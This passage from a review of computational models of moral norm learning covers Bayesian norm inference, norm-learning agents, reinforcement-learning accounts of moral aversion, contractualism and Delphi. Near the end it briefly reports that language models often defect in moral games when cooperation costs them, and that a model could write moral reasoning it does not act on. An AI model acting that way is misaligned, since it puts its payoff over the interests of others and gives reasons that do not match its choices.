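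On this assumption, it helps to observe many different people. Suppose 80% of diners return their trays if there is a norm, and only the 20% who enjoy tidying do so if there isn't. Seeing three strangers return their trays favours the norm by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, so an observer who began with even odds should be about 98% sure that the norm exists. Seeing one stranger return a tray on three different days is weaker evidence, since a tidy person would do it every time. If people never change their habits, those three observations favour the norm by only 4 to 1.

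Tan and Ong tested their account on 200 Americans with two illustrated stories. In one, Bailey leaves a tray on a restaurant table while Casey watches and can object or say nothing. In the other, Avery drops crumpled paper in the street while Darcy watches. Some participants estimated how likely the norm was, what the characters probably wanted, and how they would act with and without the norm. The researchers put these estimates into Bayes' rule to predict what other participants would infer from the characters' actions. This is a stricter test than fitting a model to the answers it is supposed to explain.

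As predicted, people became less sure of a norm when the actor ignored it, and surer again when the onlooker objected. The model that did best on average across the two stories assumed that norms affect both what people want and what they do, and its predictions correlated 0.94 with people's judgments. A model with desires and no norm did just as well in the tray story, with a correlation of 0.944, but worse in the litter story, at 0.77 against 0.93. Many participants were also certain of the norm before anyone had acted. The study therefore shows that people reason fairly consistently about familiar norms, but it is weaker evidence that they can discover unfamiliar ones.

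### Agents that learn norms from one another

Malle and colleagues wrote in 2019 that no existing algorithm could recognise a norm from what people give up to follow it. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, built agents that do something close to this. The agents earn rewards by eating apples in a simulated world. Apples grow back faster near other apples and more slowly when the river is dirty. Each agent has a marked but unfenced territory and looks like a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian".

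The agents consider 68 candidate norms, 31 prohibitions and 37 obligations, and initially give each a probability of 0.05. One norm prohibits taking apples from someone else's territory, and another requires cleaners to clean the river when it is more than 30% dirty. After seeing another agent act, an agent uses Bayes' rule to update its belief in each norm separately. It estimates how probable the action would be under a norm by planning from the other agent's point of view. For each action, it computes a value Q, which is the other agent's expected reward minus a penalty for breaking the norm. It assumes that the other agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^Q.

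Suppose an agent passes an apple on a neighbour's land and can only take it or leave it, with no later consequences. An apple is worth 1 and breaking a norm costs 1. Without the norm, taking the apple is worth 1 and leaving it is worth 0, so the agent leaves it with probability 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27. With the norm, both actions are worth 0, so the agent leaves it with probability 0.5. Each apple left alone favours the norm by about 1.86 to 1. A learner whose belief in the norm starts at 0.05 needs to see ten apples left alone before its belief exceeds 0.95, the level at which agents in the first experiment began to obey a norm. Leaving the apple counts as evidence because the learner knows that the other agent would like to eat it.

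Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan ran four experiments, with 13 runs in each condition. In the first, one learner watched three experienced agents that followed five norms. It acquired most of them within 300 steps, whereas model-free methods, which choose by stored action values, had needed millions. By the end it had found an average of 83% of the five norms, but these made up only 32% of the norms it held, or about four of thirteen. Some of the extra norms followed logically from real ones. Others came from coincidence, as when the cleaners kept the river fairly clean, so nobody moved around when it was very dirty, and the learner inferred that doing so was forbidden. It also tended to miss the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner, because farmers had to chase cleaners to pay them and often failed.

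The second experiment compared groups with and without the five norms. In groups with the norms, total reward kept rising and few fields dried out, whereas fields dried out quickly in groups without them. The duty to clean the river accounted for much of the difference. The limits on picking apples had little effect, since any gain for the orchard left the agents with fewer apples.

The third experiment replaced agents as they died. It started with six agents of different ages, three of whom already held the norms, and each newborn began with almost no belief in any norm. A prohibition on overpicking survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, because every agent could show its restraint to all the others. Obligations faded even when agents lived for 600 steps, partly because a young cleaner could learn a cleaner's duties only from the one older cleaner. Agents in this experiment also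 drew a fresh sample of norms to follow every ten steps, so they often dropped a duty halfway through, and the young saw fewer complete examples.

In the last experiment, three agents started with no norms. Each tried out norms it was unsure of, the others took this as evidence for those norms, and the three gradually came to agree. Many of the norms they settled on were useless, such as one against moving while facing east.

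These norms survive without punishment only because the designers made each agent worse off when it breaks one. The agents don't demand anything of each other, and such demands are what distinguish a norm from a habit. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan acknowledge that they studied how agents learn norms and left aside why agents follow them.

### Learning whose interests matter

The apple-eating agents adopt whatever norms they believe others follow, but people are choosier about whose standards they take on. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, model both how a child works out other people's values and how she sets her own. The values in question are the weights people put on one another's welfare. Person i's utility is:

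Uᵢ = (1 − γᵢ)Rᵢ + γᵢ Σⱼ αᵢⱼRⱼ

Rᵢ is person i's own welfare, Rⱼ is the welfare of another person j, and γᵢ is the share of i's concern that goes to others. The weight i places on j is αᵢⱼ = φᵢⱼ + Σₚ wₚfₚ(i, j), where fₚ is 1 if relationship p holds between the two people and 0 otherwise, and wₚ is how much that relationship matters to i. The relationships are kinship, membership of the same group, shared humanity, direct reciprocity (as between friends) and indirect reciprocity (membership of a wider cooperative community). The term φᵢⱼ stands for personal feelings that these relationships do not cover.

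Suppose a man has a sandwich worth 2 to him and 10 to someone hungrier. He puts a weight of 0.5 on himself, 0.4 on kin and 0.1 on everyone, so γ is 0.5. He loses 0.5 × 2 = 1 by giving the sandwich away. If the hungry person is his sister, her weight is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 and he gains 0.5 × 0.5 × 10 = 2.5 from her meal, so he gives it to her. He would gain only 0.5 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.5 from a stranger's meal, so he keeps it. But if he has grown fond of the stranger and φ is 0.3, he gains 0.5 × (0.1 + 0.3) × 10 = 2 and gives the sandwich away.

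A learner observes such choices and infers the weights behind them. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues assume that members of a group have similar weights, scattered around a group average that the learner also has to estimate. The learner can therefore use what it learns about one member to estimate the weights of others. The researchers simulated a society of 20 agents in two groups, and a learner that saw up to 2,000 choices, mostly by its relatives and its own group. It quickly learned their values but remained unsure about the other group's.

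The learner then sets its own weights close to those of the people it values, which the researchers call external alignment. It maximises −Σᵢ αᵢ Σₚ (wₚ − wₚᵢ)², where αᵢ is how much it values person i and wₚᵢ is that person's weight on principle p. For each principle, the solution is the average of the wₚᵢ, weighted by αᵢ. If a girl values her mother three times as much as her teacher, and her mother gives people in general a weight of 0.1 while her teacher gives them 0.5, she adopts (3 × 0.1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.2. Her new weights may lead her to value more people, whose weights then enter the average.

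Averaging can spread values but cannot produce values outside the range people already hold. The model can produce them through internal alignment, in which the learner adjusts its principles to fit its feelings about individuals. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues give the example of Huckleberry Finn, who grows attached to Jim, a runaway slave, although Huck's principles give Jim little weight. Huck can remove the inconsistency by giving more weight to everyone.

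In simulations over several generations, the researchers gave some agents a new attachment to a randomly chosen person. When 25% of agents in each generation formed one, mostly impartial values prevailed after three generations. With 15%, this took many generations, and with 5%, very little changed. If agents formed attachments mainly to people they met often, who were mostly from their own group, the change took about ten generations even at 25%. Without internal alignment, values hardly changed, no matter how many agents formed new attachments.

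The model reproduces the broad historical pattern of an "expanding circle" of moral concern, but the researchers did not test it against human data. They set the attachments by hand, and the speed of change depends on them. Affection for their own group did not make impartial agents partial again, which the researchers call a possible "moral ratchet". But when they made a learner hate one person, its concern narrowed. People can also resolve a conflict between their attachments and their principles in other ways. A father with homophobic views who learns that his son is gay may change his principles, but he may instead make an exception for his son or love him less.

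Some evidence from outside the model favours internal alignment. May notes that American attitudes to gay people changed across age groups, ethnicities and religious denominations, so younger generations replacing older ones explains little of the change. He suspects that many people came to accept gay people in general because they already loved a relative or friend who came out. This explanation is a problem for a theory in which people learn rules mainly from what others call violations.

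The model does not allow for rules that hold whatever the consequences, such as "don't lie", although Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues hope to add them. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) applies the approach to autonomous vehicles, with a model that learns from human moral judgments.

### Working out what everyone would accept

Inference from examples can recover only rules that somebody already follows. *Resource-rational contractualism* (Levine, Chater, Tenenbaum and Cushman, 2024) offers an account of where new rules and exceptions come from. It draws on contractualism, which *The Cognitive Mechanisms of Contractualist Moral Decision-Making* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) defines as the theory that an act is permissible if everyone it affects could reasonably agree to it.

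The four researchers summarise their view in *I Know I Should* (2025), a symposium by Leibo, Levine and colleagues. People have conflicting interests but need each other's help, so they look for arrangements that benefit everyone. Negotiating every encounter would take too long, so people use quicker methods that usually reach a similar result, such as following a rule or estimating the consequences. "Resource-rational" refers to this sensible use of limited time and thought.

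The hungry man without his wallet could reason this way when the shopkeeper is out of the room. The sandwich cost the shop 3, sells for 5 and is worth 8 to him. If he takes it and pays tomorrow, the shop gains 2 and he gains 3. If the shopkeeper expects him to pay with probability p, the shop's expected gain is 5p − 3, which is positive when p is above 0.6. He might conclude that a trusted regular may take a sandwich and leave a note but a stranger may not, even if nobody taught him this exception. However, he is imagining the shopkeeper's consent while hungry, so he may well overestimate how trustworthy he seems.

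A related shortcut is to ask "What if everybody did that?" *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) presents a computational model of this reasoning. One customer who takes five cubes of free cheese does no harm, but if everyone took five, 12 customers would empty a plate of 60.

Experiments give the theory some support. In *Resource-rational moral judgment*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2023) raised the stakes in two dilemmas and found that people then relied less on a general rule and more on a method that took more effort. The evidence that language models do the same was mixed. In *Resource‐Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment*, Trujillo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) have since begun to model imagined negotiation probabilistically.

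The theory drew 27 published commentaries in 2026. Lloyd argues in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism* that it cannot easily explain people's moral judgments about animals or future generations, neither of which can bargain. In *What is Morality for?*, Lieder, Cheung and Maier compare it with consequentialism, which one could also combine with limited resources. If so, the finding that people think harder when more is at stake does not favour contractualism, because a consequentialist with limited time should do that too. In *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues accept that the commentaries clarify the theory's limitations, and they revise it in response.

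### Who supplies the candidate rules?

In all the Bayesian models above, the modeller decides which rules the learner can consider, so a critic can fairly say that much of the learning was done before the program started. The ideal learner in the island study had only two rules to consider, although participants could imagine many. The apple-eating agents had 68, and the learner in the Kleiman-Weiner model already knew that kinship and group membership might matter.

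The size principle makes this choice especially important. In the shop example, suppose the manager objected to three different kinds of taking. A rule that forbids exactly those three kinds fits the evidence better than the rule that covers four, by a factor of (4/3)³, or about 2.4. With enough examples, the learner would always favour the rule that merely lists what it has seen. Partington and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The usual solution is to give such rules a low prior or leave them out, so the generalisation comes partly from the prior.

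Defenders of these models can reply that every learner must start with something, and that a small vocabulary can generate many rules. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan built their 68 norms by combining a few terms such as "apple", "property" and "cleaner", and they suggest that language models could propose candidates for wider use. Overhypotheses also let a learner acquire some of its priors from experience. These replies make the models more plausible as engineering but weaken the case against an innate moral grammar. Nichols and colleagues can use the size principle to explain why a learner who already distinguishes causing harm from allowing it would choose a rule against causing it, but not how the learner came to make that distinction.

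### Do people really reason this way?

Exact Bayesian inference is often impossible even for a computer. With 68 candidate norms there are 2⁶⁸ possible sets of norms, about 295 billion billion, so Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents update their belief in each norm separately. This shortcut is one reason the agents believe in too many norms, because they don't lower their belief in overlapping norms when one norm fully explains what they saw. People must also take shortcuts, and these may matter more for predicting their behaviour than the exact inference they approximate.

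Many modellers accept this. Partington and colleagues describe their model as a computational-level analysis, the neuroscientist David Marr's term for an account of what problem the mind solves rather than the steps it takes to solve it. The defence is reasonable, but it limits what the evidence can show. If 28% of adults extend a rule to another group, each adult may be 28% confident that the rule applies to that group, or 28% may be certain that it does and the rest certain that it doesn't. Tracking each person's confidence as examples arrive one at a time would help separate these possibilities, and would also test whether confidence grows as fast as the size principle implies.

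Some moral learning may involve no inference about rules. *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026) notes that model-free decisions persist, and argues that computational capacity alone does not determine which moral process people use. People probably learn the exceptions to rules partly through reinforcement, according to May. Parents tell children not to lie and seldom list the exceptions, but over the years children find that nobody punishes white lies, and that these lies often don't hurt the people who hear them.

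## Norms as values learned from reward and punishment

In 2013 the psychologists Fiery Cushman and Molly Crockett separately proposed that much of moral judgment rests on reinforcement learning. On their accounts, people's reluctance to hit or push others comes largely from values stored through model-free learning, while their concern for consequences is model-based.

### Valuing acts and valuing outcomes

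In *Action, Outcome, and Value*, Cushman (2013) identifies a weakness in Greene's contrast between emotion and controlled thought. People who would divert the trolley must care about the five lives as well as count them, so the "cognitive" side involves feeling. The "emotional" side must also process information, because it responds to details such as whether someone pushes the victim or flips a switch. Cushman therefore suggests that both processes combine thought and feeling, but one assigns value to actions and the other to outcomes.

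The stored value of an act, Q, changes by the rule given earlier, in which r is the reward and α the learning rate:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Suppose a girl starts pushing other children in the playground. The value she assigns to pushing, Q, begins at 0, her learning rate, α, is 0.5, and every push brings a crying victim and a scolding, together worth −8. After one push Q is −4, after two it is −6, and after three it is −7.

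Later she plays the villain in a school play and has to push a classmate onto a mattress. She knows this will do no harm, and she expects applause worth 3. But Q is still −7, because it does not record that the earlier pushes were bad because somebody cried. If she gives the prediction and the stored value equal weight, they add up to −4 and she refuses. If she gives the prediction three times as much weight, the total is 9 − 7 = 2, and she goes ahead uneasily. Two successful rehearsals would raise Q to −2 and then to 0.5. She might still hate pushing in the playground, since Q belongs to an act in a particular situation. Cushman's example is that people are averse to swinging a hammer at a shin but not at a nail.

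This explains the two trolley cases. Pushing people usually ends badly, so the push has a negative stored value that competes with the prediction that it will save five lives. Flipping a switch has no such history, so it lacks that negative value. Cushman also uses the theory to explain why people judge harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions. Punishment lowers the value of the act that preceded it but has little effect on the value of doing nothing, so people have to think about an omission's consequences to condemn it. In a brain-imaging study that Cushman cites, activity in regions linked with cognitive control rose with people's condemnation of harmful omissions but not of harmful acts.

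Few people have pushed anyone off a bridge, so people must learn some of these values without direct experience. Cushman points to evidence that they also learn them by watching others and from instruction. Crockett (2013), in *Models of morality*, describes another way, based on a class of algorithms called Dyna, that could turn an explicit rule into a gut feeling. The model-based system simulates an act, predicts the result, and uses the simulated reward in the same update. A boy who takes his parents' warnings seriously and vividly imagines three pushes could end up with the same −7 as the girl.

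### Crockett's third system

Crockett adds a Pavlovian system, which produces fixed reflexes to approach good things and to withdraw or freeze when something bad is coming. The brain adds up the values that the three systems assign to each act, then converts the totals into probabilities of choosing each act, using the same kind of formula that Clarion uses to pick a level of explicitness.

The Pavlovian system can also interfere with planning. People thinking through a sequence of events tend to stop at the first terrible one, which Crockett calls pruning. She uses this to explain why people object more to harm that serves as a means than to harm that is a side effect. Suppose one switch diverts a trolley away from five people onto a side track, where it kills a man. Another switch drops a man through a trapdoor so that his body stops the trolley. If each life counts as 1, using either switch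 is worth 5 − 1 = 4. On the side track, the man's death and the rescue lie on separate branches, so pruning the death leaves 5. With the trapdoor, the rescue happens only because of the death, so pruning removes both and leaves 0.

Cushman attributes the same difference to learning. Using the man's body requires adopting the subgoal "harm a person", which has usually led to bad outcomes, whereas "divert a trolley" has not.

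Crockett's account fits several findings about the brain. Researchers have linked serotonin with Pavlovian predictions of bad events, and drugs that raise serotonin make people less willing to endorse harming one person to save others. Stress, which shifts control from the model-based to the model-free system, has a similar effect. But Crockett knew of these results when she wrote, and Greene's theory could probably accommodate them too.

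### Pretend murder

The most striking evidence comes from an experiment in *Simulating Murder* (Cushman, Gray and colleagues, 2012) that resembles the girl's school play. Participants hit an experimenter's false leg with a hammer and his rubber hand with a rock, fired a disabled metal gun in his face, drew a rubber knife across his throat, and smacked a lifelike baby doll against a table. The researchers told them each time that the act was pretend and would hurt nobody. A second group watched someone else do the same. A third group performed harmless acts that took similar effort, such as hammering an imaginary nail or smacking a hand broom against a table.

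Cushman and colleagues measured how far participants' blood vessels constricted, a sign of stress. In the minute before an act, resistance to blood flow rose by an average of 75 units among people about to perform a pretend harm, 34 among those about to watch one, and 29 among those about to do something harmless. If imagining an injured victim had caused the stress, watching should have been about as stressful as doing. They conclude that people are averse to the act itself as well as to its results.

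These data have limitations. The researchers excluded 34 of the 108 participants from the physiological analysis, 33 because of faulty equipment, errors or implausible readings, and one who refused to perform any of the acts. Participants who only watched the acts reported feeling as bad afterwards as those who performed them. People whose blood vessels constricted more were less willing to endorse harming one person to save several in later dilemmas (a correlation of −0.32), but this link was no stronger among those who had performed the acts. Participants holding a replica gun may also have worried about how they looked or whether they had misunderstood the instructions. Because the study did not examine participants' pasts, an innate aversion to violent movements would explain the results just as well as a learned one.

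Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) used questionnaires to connect this aversion with moral judgment. They asked people how upset they would be by harmless acts that look violent, such as stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife, and by injuries the respondents did not cause, such as a footballer breaking his leg. Expected distress at the harmless acts strongly predicted whether people rejected sacrificing one person to save several, even when the two tests were two years apart. Expected distress at the injuries predicted it weakly or not at all.

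### Is aversion enough for a moral judgment?

People dislike many acts without thinking them wrong. Ayars (2016), in *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?*, imagines Sam, who has coffee at the same café every morning until an armed robber threatens the customers. The robbery produces a huge prediction error, and Sam may never want to enter a café again, but he will not condemn others for drinking coffee there. Similarly, Ayars thinks the participants who smacked the doll surely did not believe they were doing anything immoral.

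Miller and Cushman (2013), in *Aversive for Me, Wrong for You*, argue that people condemn harmful acts by others partly because they would find those acts aversive to perform. This does not answer the objection, because Sam would also find it aversive to sit in the café. The questionnaire results do not answer it either, because, as Ayars points out, people who firmly accept a rule against harm might both condemn the push and dislike stage knives.

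The best reply is a compromise that Ayars allows. People judge an act wrong only when they recognise that it breaks a rule, and their aversion to the act gives the rule its force. Sam knows of no rule against coffee, and the participants knew that the rule against hurting babies does not cover dolls. Pushing a man off a bridge, however, breaks a rule and also feels terrible.

The compromise removes much of the theory's appeal, which was that it explained these judgments without any stored rules. A learner would still need to acquire the rules by instruction or inference. But the combination helps explain self-control, because the stored value of stealing could be the quantity that Bello and Bridewell's account lacks. It could also explain how someone can know a rule but hardly be moved by it. The psychologist James Blair has proposed that psychopaths respond weakly to other people's distress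 and so fail to develop the usual aversion to causing it.

Ayars also doubts that moral judgments vary with people's experience as the theory implies. About 90% of people condemn the push, and children do so from age three. In an online study of 8,778 people, men were slightly more willing than women to approve of such sacrifices, although boys use and see more violence than girls and so might be expected to learn a stronger aversion.

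The update rule offers a partial defence, because Q approaches the average result of an act and soon stops depending on how often the person has performed it. With α at 0.5, three punished pushes take Q seven-eighths of the way to −8, and seven more lower it by only about 1 more. A sheltered child and a rough one could therefore end up with similar values if adults react to them in similar ways. The values should depend on how pushing usually turns out, so a bully who regularly gets the toy he wants should find the footbridge push less objectionable than a child who always gets caught. Ayars found little evidence on such predictions in 2016. Experiments that fit learning models to moral choices can test these predictions more directly, since the researchers control what follows each choice.

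It is also unclear what counts as the same act. Cushman predicted that people would judge typical ways of causing harm more harshly than unusual ones, but people object just as much to pushing the man with a long pole as to pushing him by hand. The stored value could instead belong to a more abstract act, such as "harm a person by force", which Cushman allows. But if theorists can choose the description after seeing the result, the theory can fit almost anything. Bayesian models have a similar problem with their lists of candidate rules.

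Ayars's remaining objection concerns Cushman's explanation of the distinction between means and side effects. Someone who diverts the trolley also knows that he will kill a man, so the theory works only if people have been punished more for harming others on purpose than for knowingly harming them as a side effect. It is not clear that they have, since a child who pulls a toy off a shelf knowing that the others will fall and break also gets into trouble. Crockett's explanation largely avoids this objection because pruning depends on the structure of the plan and does not require a difference in past punishments.

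### What a norm changes

Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, reviews experiments in which adults rated faces or pieces of music and then learned whether other people agreed. Agreement activated the brain's reward system, and disagreement activated areas that process punishment. Strangers' opinions could therefore train the same values as parents' scolding, though judgments of faces and music are very different from moral norms. Birch (2023), in *Affect Is at the Heart of Norm Psychology*, doubts that model-free learning and a liking for predictability can explain all automatic norm-following.

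Morris and Cushman (2018), in *A Common Framework for Theories of Norm Compliance*, use reinforcement learning to compare explanations of why people follow norms. They ask which quantities in a person's decision a norm might change. If people obey because they fear punishment, the norm has changed the consequences they predict. If they obey because they care about fairness, it has changed how rewarding they find an outcome. If they obey from habit, it has changed the stored value of the act. An explicit rule that someone has adopted can also make compliance itself rewarding.

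These explanations make different predictions about the hungry man and the unguarded sandwich:

| Why he normally leaves it | Nobody could find out | The shop is about to throw it away, but a guard is watching | The shopkeeper says he may have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of punishment | Takes it | Leaves it | Takes it |
| Concern for the shopkeeper's loss | Leaves it | Takes it | Takes it |
| Stored aversion to taking food | Leaves it | Leaves it | Hesitates |
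| A rule against taking things without permission | Leaves it | Leaves it | Takes it |

Most people probably have several of these reasons at once, so an experiment would have to estimate how much each contributes. It would also have to vary the norm. Morris and Cushman note that many studies show that a change such as time pressure affects how generous or cooperative people are, but often do not check whether the effect disappears without a norm.

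### Agents trained with moral rewards

The designer of an artificial agent decides what counts as a reward. An agent trained on a video game that rewards theft will learn to steal, so some researchers have tried putting morality into the reward.

The philosopher Julia Haas made an early theoretical proposal in *Moral gridworlds* (2020). A gridworld is a simulated board on which an agent moves from square to square and collects rewards. Haas describes one in which the agent learns to trade off profit against fair dealing, as people do in economists' bargaining experiments. For example, one square might give the agent 10 points and its partner none, while another gives the agent 6 and its partner 4. If the agent also receives 5 points for an even-handed deal, it will learn to prefer the second square, where its total is 11. Haas offers this as a way to study human moral cognition and eventually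 to build agents whose moral conduct passes for human. *How the evaluative nature of the mind might help*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's account of a seminar by Haas, treats whether AI should incorporate morality at all as a separate question.

The computer scientists Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi have trained agents, including language models, on repeated games such as the prisoner's dilemma, with a different reward for each moral theory. Suppose, for example, that two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 4 and the other gets nothing. An agent rewarded with its own payoff does better in each round by defecting.

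A utilitarian reward can be the sum of both players' payoffs. Cooperating then earns 6 instead of 4 against a cooperator, and 4 instead of 2 against a defector, so the agent learns to cooperate even with someone who exploits it. A deontological reward can be the agent's own payoff minus a penalty of 3 for defecting against a partner who cooperated in the previous round. If the partner keeps cooperating, the agent gets 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so it learns to cooperate, but if the partner keeps defecting, the penalty never applies and the agent learns to defect.

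In a new game where a lone defector gets 9, the utilitarian agent should defect against a cooperator, because the total is 9 instead of 6. An agent that had merely learned to cooperate would keep cooperating. The deontological agent should also defect, because its reward after the penalty is 9 − 3 = 6, which is more than the 3 it would get by cooperating. It will break its rule if the reward is large enough, whereas people who believe in moral rules often think the rules hold whatever the reward.

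*MoralReason* (2025) reports that Tennant and colleagues showed that a trained language model carried its moral framework over to similar games. It also argues that the long training and the similarity between the games make it hard to tell how far the model generalised. A language model also learns many norms from text before reward training, so a fair test has to compare it with the same model before that reward training.

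Such an agent can also learn from examples instead of rewards. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Chen and Hansen, 2025) calculated the best choices in a prisoner's dilemma for a selfish player and for a moral one, and trained GPT-4o to copy them. The moral player was *homo moralis*, a model from economics that gives some weight to what would happen if everyone acted the same way. *MoralReason* criticizes both projects for training the agents' choices and ignoring the reasoning behind them, and tries to train both. This may make an agent easier to understand, but an agent rewarded for moral reasoning could also learn to write the expected argument without using it to choose.

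An agent that behaves morally in one setting may stop when doing so conflicts with its own interests. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tested language models in repeated prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games, in which each player gains by leaving others to provide something that benefits everyone. Even when the instructions gave the game an explicit moral context, the models often failed to act morally, particularly when doing so would reduce their own payoff.

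### Obeying a norm without having one

A model-free agent can comply perfectly with a norm without representing it. It stores only a number, such as "cooperate: 5.2", and no record that people in a community cooperate or demand that others do. By Malle and colleagues' definition, such an agent does not have the norm in mind. In *Building machines that learn and think about morality*, Burr and Keeling suggest that a moral agent should be able to switch between model-free and model-based reasoning.

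*A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* proposes measuring how intrinsically motivated someone is by how much their compliance depends on outside rewards, which could be tested by removing the rewards. An agent that cooperates 95% of the time with rewards and 94% without them would seem to value cooperation for its own sake. But an agent acting from habit would also keep cooperating at first, because the stored value of cooperating falls only after enough unrewarded trials.

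A better test would change the norm and the rewards separately, and tell the agent about each change before it experiences the results. In one condition, the penalties for defecting have ended but the community still expects cooperation. In another, the community has dropped the norm but a faulty program still imposes the penalties. An agent that plans around incentives should change its behaviour in the first condition. An agent that follows the norm because the community expects it should change in the second, at least if the penalties are small. An agent that runs on stored values should not change its behaviour in either condition.

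A person who has fully internalised a norm might not change either. A researcher could distinguish this person from someone acting from habit by introducing an unfamiliar act that the norm covers, such as secretly delaying a payment the partner needs. Someone who understands the norm can apply it to the new act immediately, but a stored value for "defect" helps only if the agent already classes the delay as defecting.

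## Norms as patterns learned from human text

A language model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. People constantly write about how others behave and what they think of that behavior, so the text contains plenty of information about what communities do and demand, unlike the single number per act that a simpler agent stores. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) argue in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* that people follow norms in much the same way as a language model continues a text.

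### What someone like me does here

Leibo and colleagues' model is based on the idea, from the political scientists March and Olsen, that people act as if they had asked what kind of situation they are in, what kind of person they are, and what such a person does in such a situation. The model has a memory, a prediction network and a global workspace, the shared store that LIDA and ARCADIA also use. When an observation enters the workspace, the model retrieves similar memories. The network generates answers to the first two questions and adds them to the workspace, then predicts what this person will do next. The model takes the predicted action and stores the whole episode in memory.

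In their example, Alice is hungry, likes apples, and sees an apple and a banana. The most likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, it becomes most likely that she eats the banana. A memory that eating apples is forbidden would have the same effect here, but it would also change what she does in many other situations.

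No step in this process computes a reward. Alice may have goals, such as making money, but they are more text for the network to continue. She follows a convention because of the weight of precedent, which Leibo and colleagues define by imagining changes to her memory. Suppose a customer remembers 20 occasions when people at a counter paid before eating, and he nearly always pays first himself. Now imagine rewriting some of those memories so that people ate first. If it takes 12 changed memories to make him more likely than not to eat first, the weight of precedent is 12/20, or 0.6.

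Self-control hardly appears in the theory, but one of its examples comes close. The speed limit on a road is 65 miles per hour, but most people drive at 75. A driver may keep to 65 when he thinks of himself as law-abiding and drive at 75 when he thinks of himself as someone in a hurry. The hungry man might likewise resist the sandwich by remembering that he is an honest customer. This resembles Bello and Bridewell's view, but in this theory the probability of each continuation determines what a person does, and nobody can yet measure that probability in a human brain.

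### Sanctions, rules and changing norms

Leibo and colleagues call behaviour normative when a widespread, conventional pattern of approval or disapproval encourages it. Disapproval can change the behaviour of people it was not directed at. Someone who hears that a shopkeeper shouted at a customer for eating a sandwich without paying has a new precedent to draw on, even if he has never visited the shop. A theory based on reward has to explain why scolding the customer would also punish someone who only heard about it. People also learn by convention which acts express disapproval, so the modeller does not have to specify them.

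Explicit norms, such as laws and proverbs, are sentences in memory, and they affect behaviour only when something brings them into the workspace. Implicit norms are built into the prediction network. For example, most people know roughly how close to stand to someone during a conversation, but could not state a rule that everyone would accept. If a person retrieves an explicit norm often enough, the network gradually absorbs it, which Leibo and colleagues call consolidation. Deleting the memory of the rule would remove the norm before consolidation but not after.

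Some patients with injuries to the orbitofrontal cortex, behind the eyes, make crude remarks to strangers but can still behave properly with effort. Leibo and colleagues suggest that these patients have lost implicit norms and have to rely on explicit ones. They also think that implicit norms usually override explicit ones in private, where nobody can punish the person. People may therefore obey a new law at first only when someone is watching, and later come to follow it when they are alone. This account of norm internalisation could be tested by following people for months after a law changes.

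Norms tend to persist because each act of disapproval sets a precedent for the next. One person cannot change a norm alone, but a large enough group can. In an experiment that Leibo and colleagues cite, whole groups switched to a new convention once more than about 25% of their members used it.

Leibo and colleagues argue that their theory can explain everything a reward-based theory can, because a powerful enough network could continue a text that begins by stating a goal and asking for the best action. They also argue that their theory is simpler because the modeller does not have to invent a reward function. But if a network can imitate any decision-maker, the theory rules out very little unless it limits what people's networks have learned. The claim that the theory is simpler also ignores the complexity of the network, which contains an enormous number of learned parameters. So far,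 the theory mostly explains findings about human psychology that were already known.

### Delphi

Delphi shows how much everyday moral judgment a program can learn from examples. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) trained it on 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations, mainly from educated white Americans whom researchers had paid online. They started with an 11-billion-parameter language model already trained on common-sense questions.

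Delphi's judgments can change with small details of a situation. It rates killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. On judgments outside its training data, it agreed with the human raters 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3 and 79.5% for GPT-4. Part of this lead probably comes from exposure to these raters' answers, because GPT-3 rose to 82.8% when its prompt included some examples. Delphi still reached 86.9% when trained on a thousandth of the examples, which suggests that the network had already learned most of the pattern from ordinary text, as Leibo and colleagues would expect.

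Delphi makes mistakes that people rarely make. It misjudged "performing genocide if it creates jobs", apparently because it had seen few examples that traded a vast harm against an ordinary benefit. It also called eating with the left hand normal in India, where many people find it offensive. Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 kinds of people to make about 8,000 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of them overall, but about 6% of those that referred to people's wealth or class. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", Delphi rejected only 0.2% overall. It may have treated the original wording partly as a description of the world, in which many poor people are denied their rights.

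More training on the kinds of question Delphi had got wrong reduced the 1.3% to 0.7%. In another version, the researchers broke each situation into parts, collected Delphi's verdicts on the parts, added verdicts from ten general moral rules, and used a program to find the most consistent combination. Like Olson's axioms, the rules can override what Delphi has learned from people's statements.

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) reported in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* that the public sent more than four million queries to an online demonstration of Delphi. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objects that a program that returns a moral verdict on any situation is in effect telling people what to do, even if its makers only meant to predict opinions. The objection has some force because Delphi gives a single verdict, such as "it's rude" or "it's wrong", which conveys something about the strength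 of the demand but not how many people would disagree.

### Biases that people do not share

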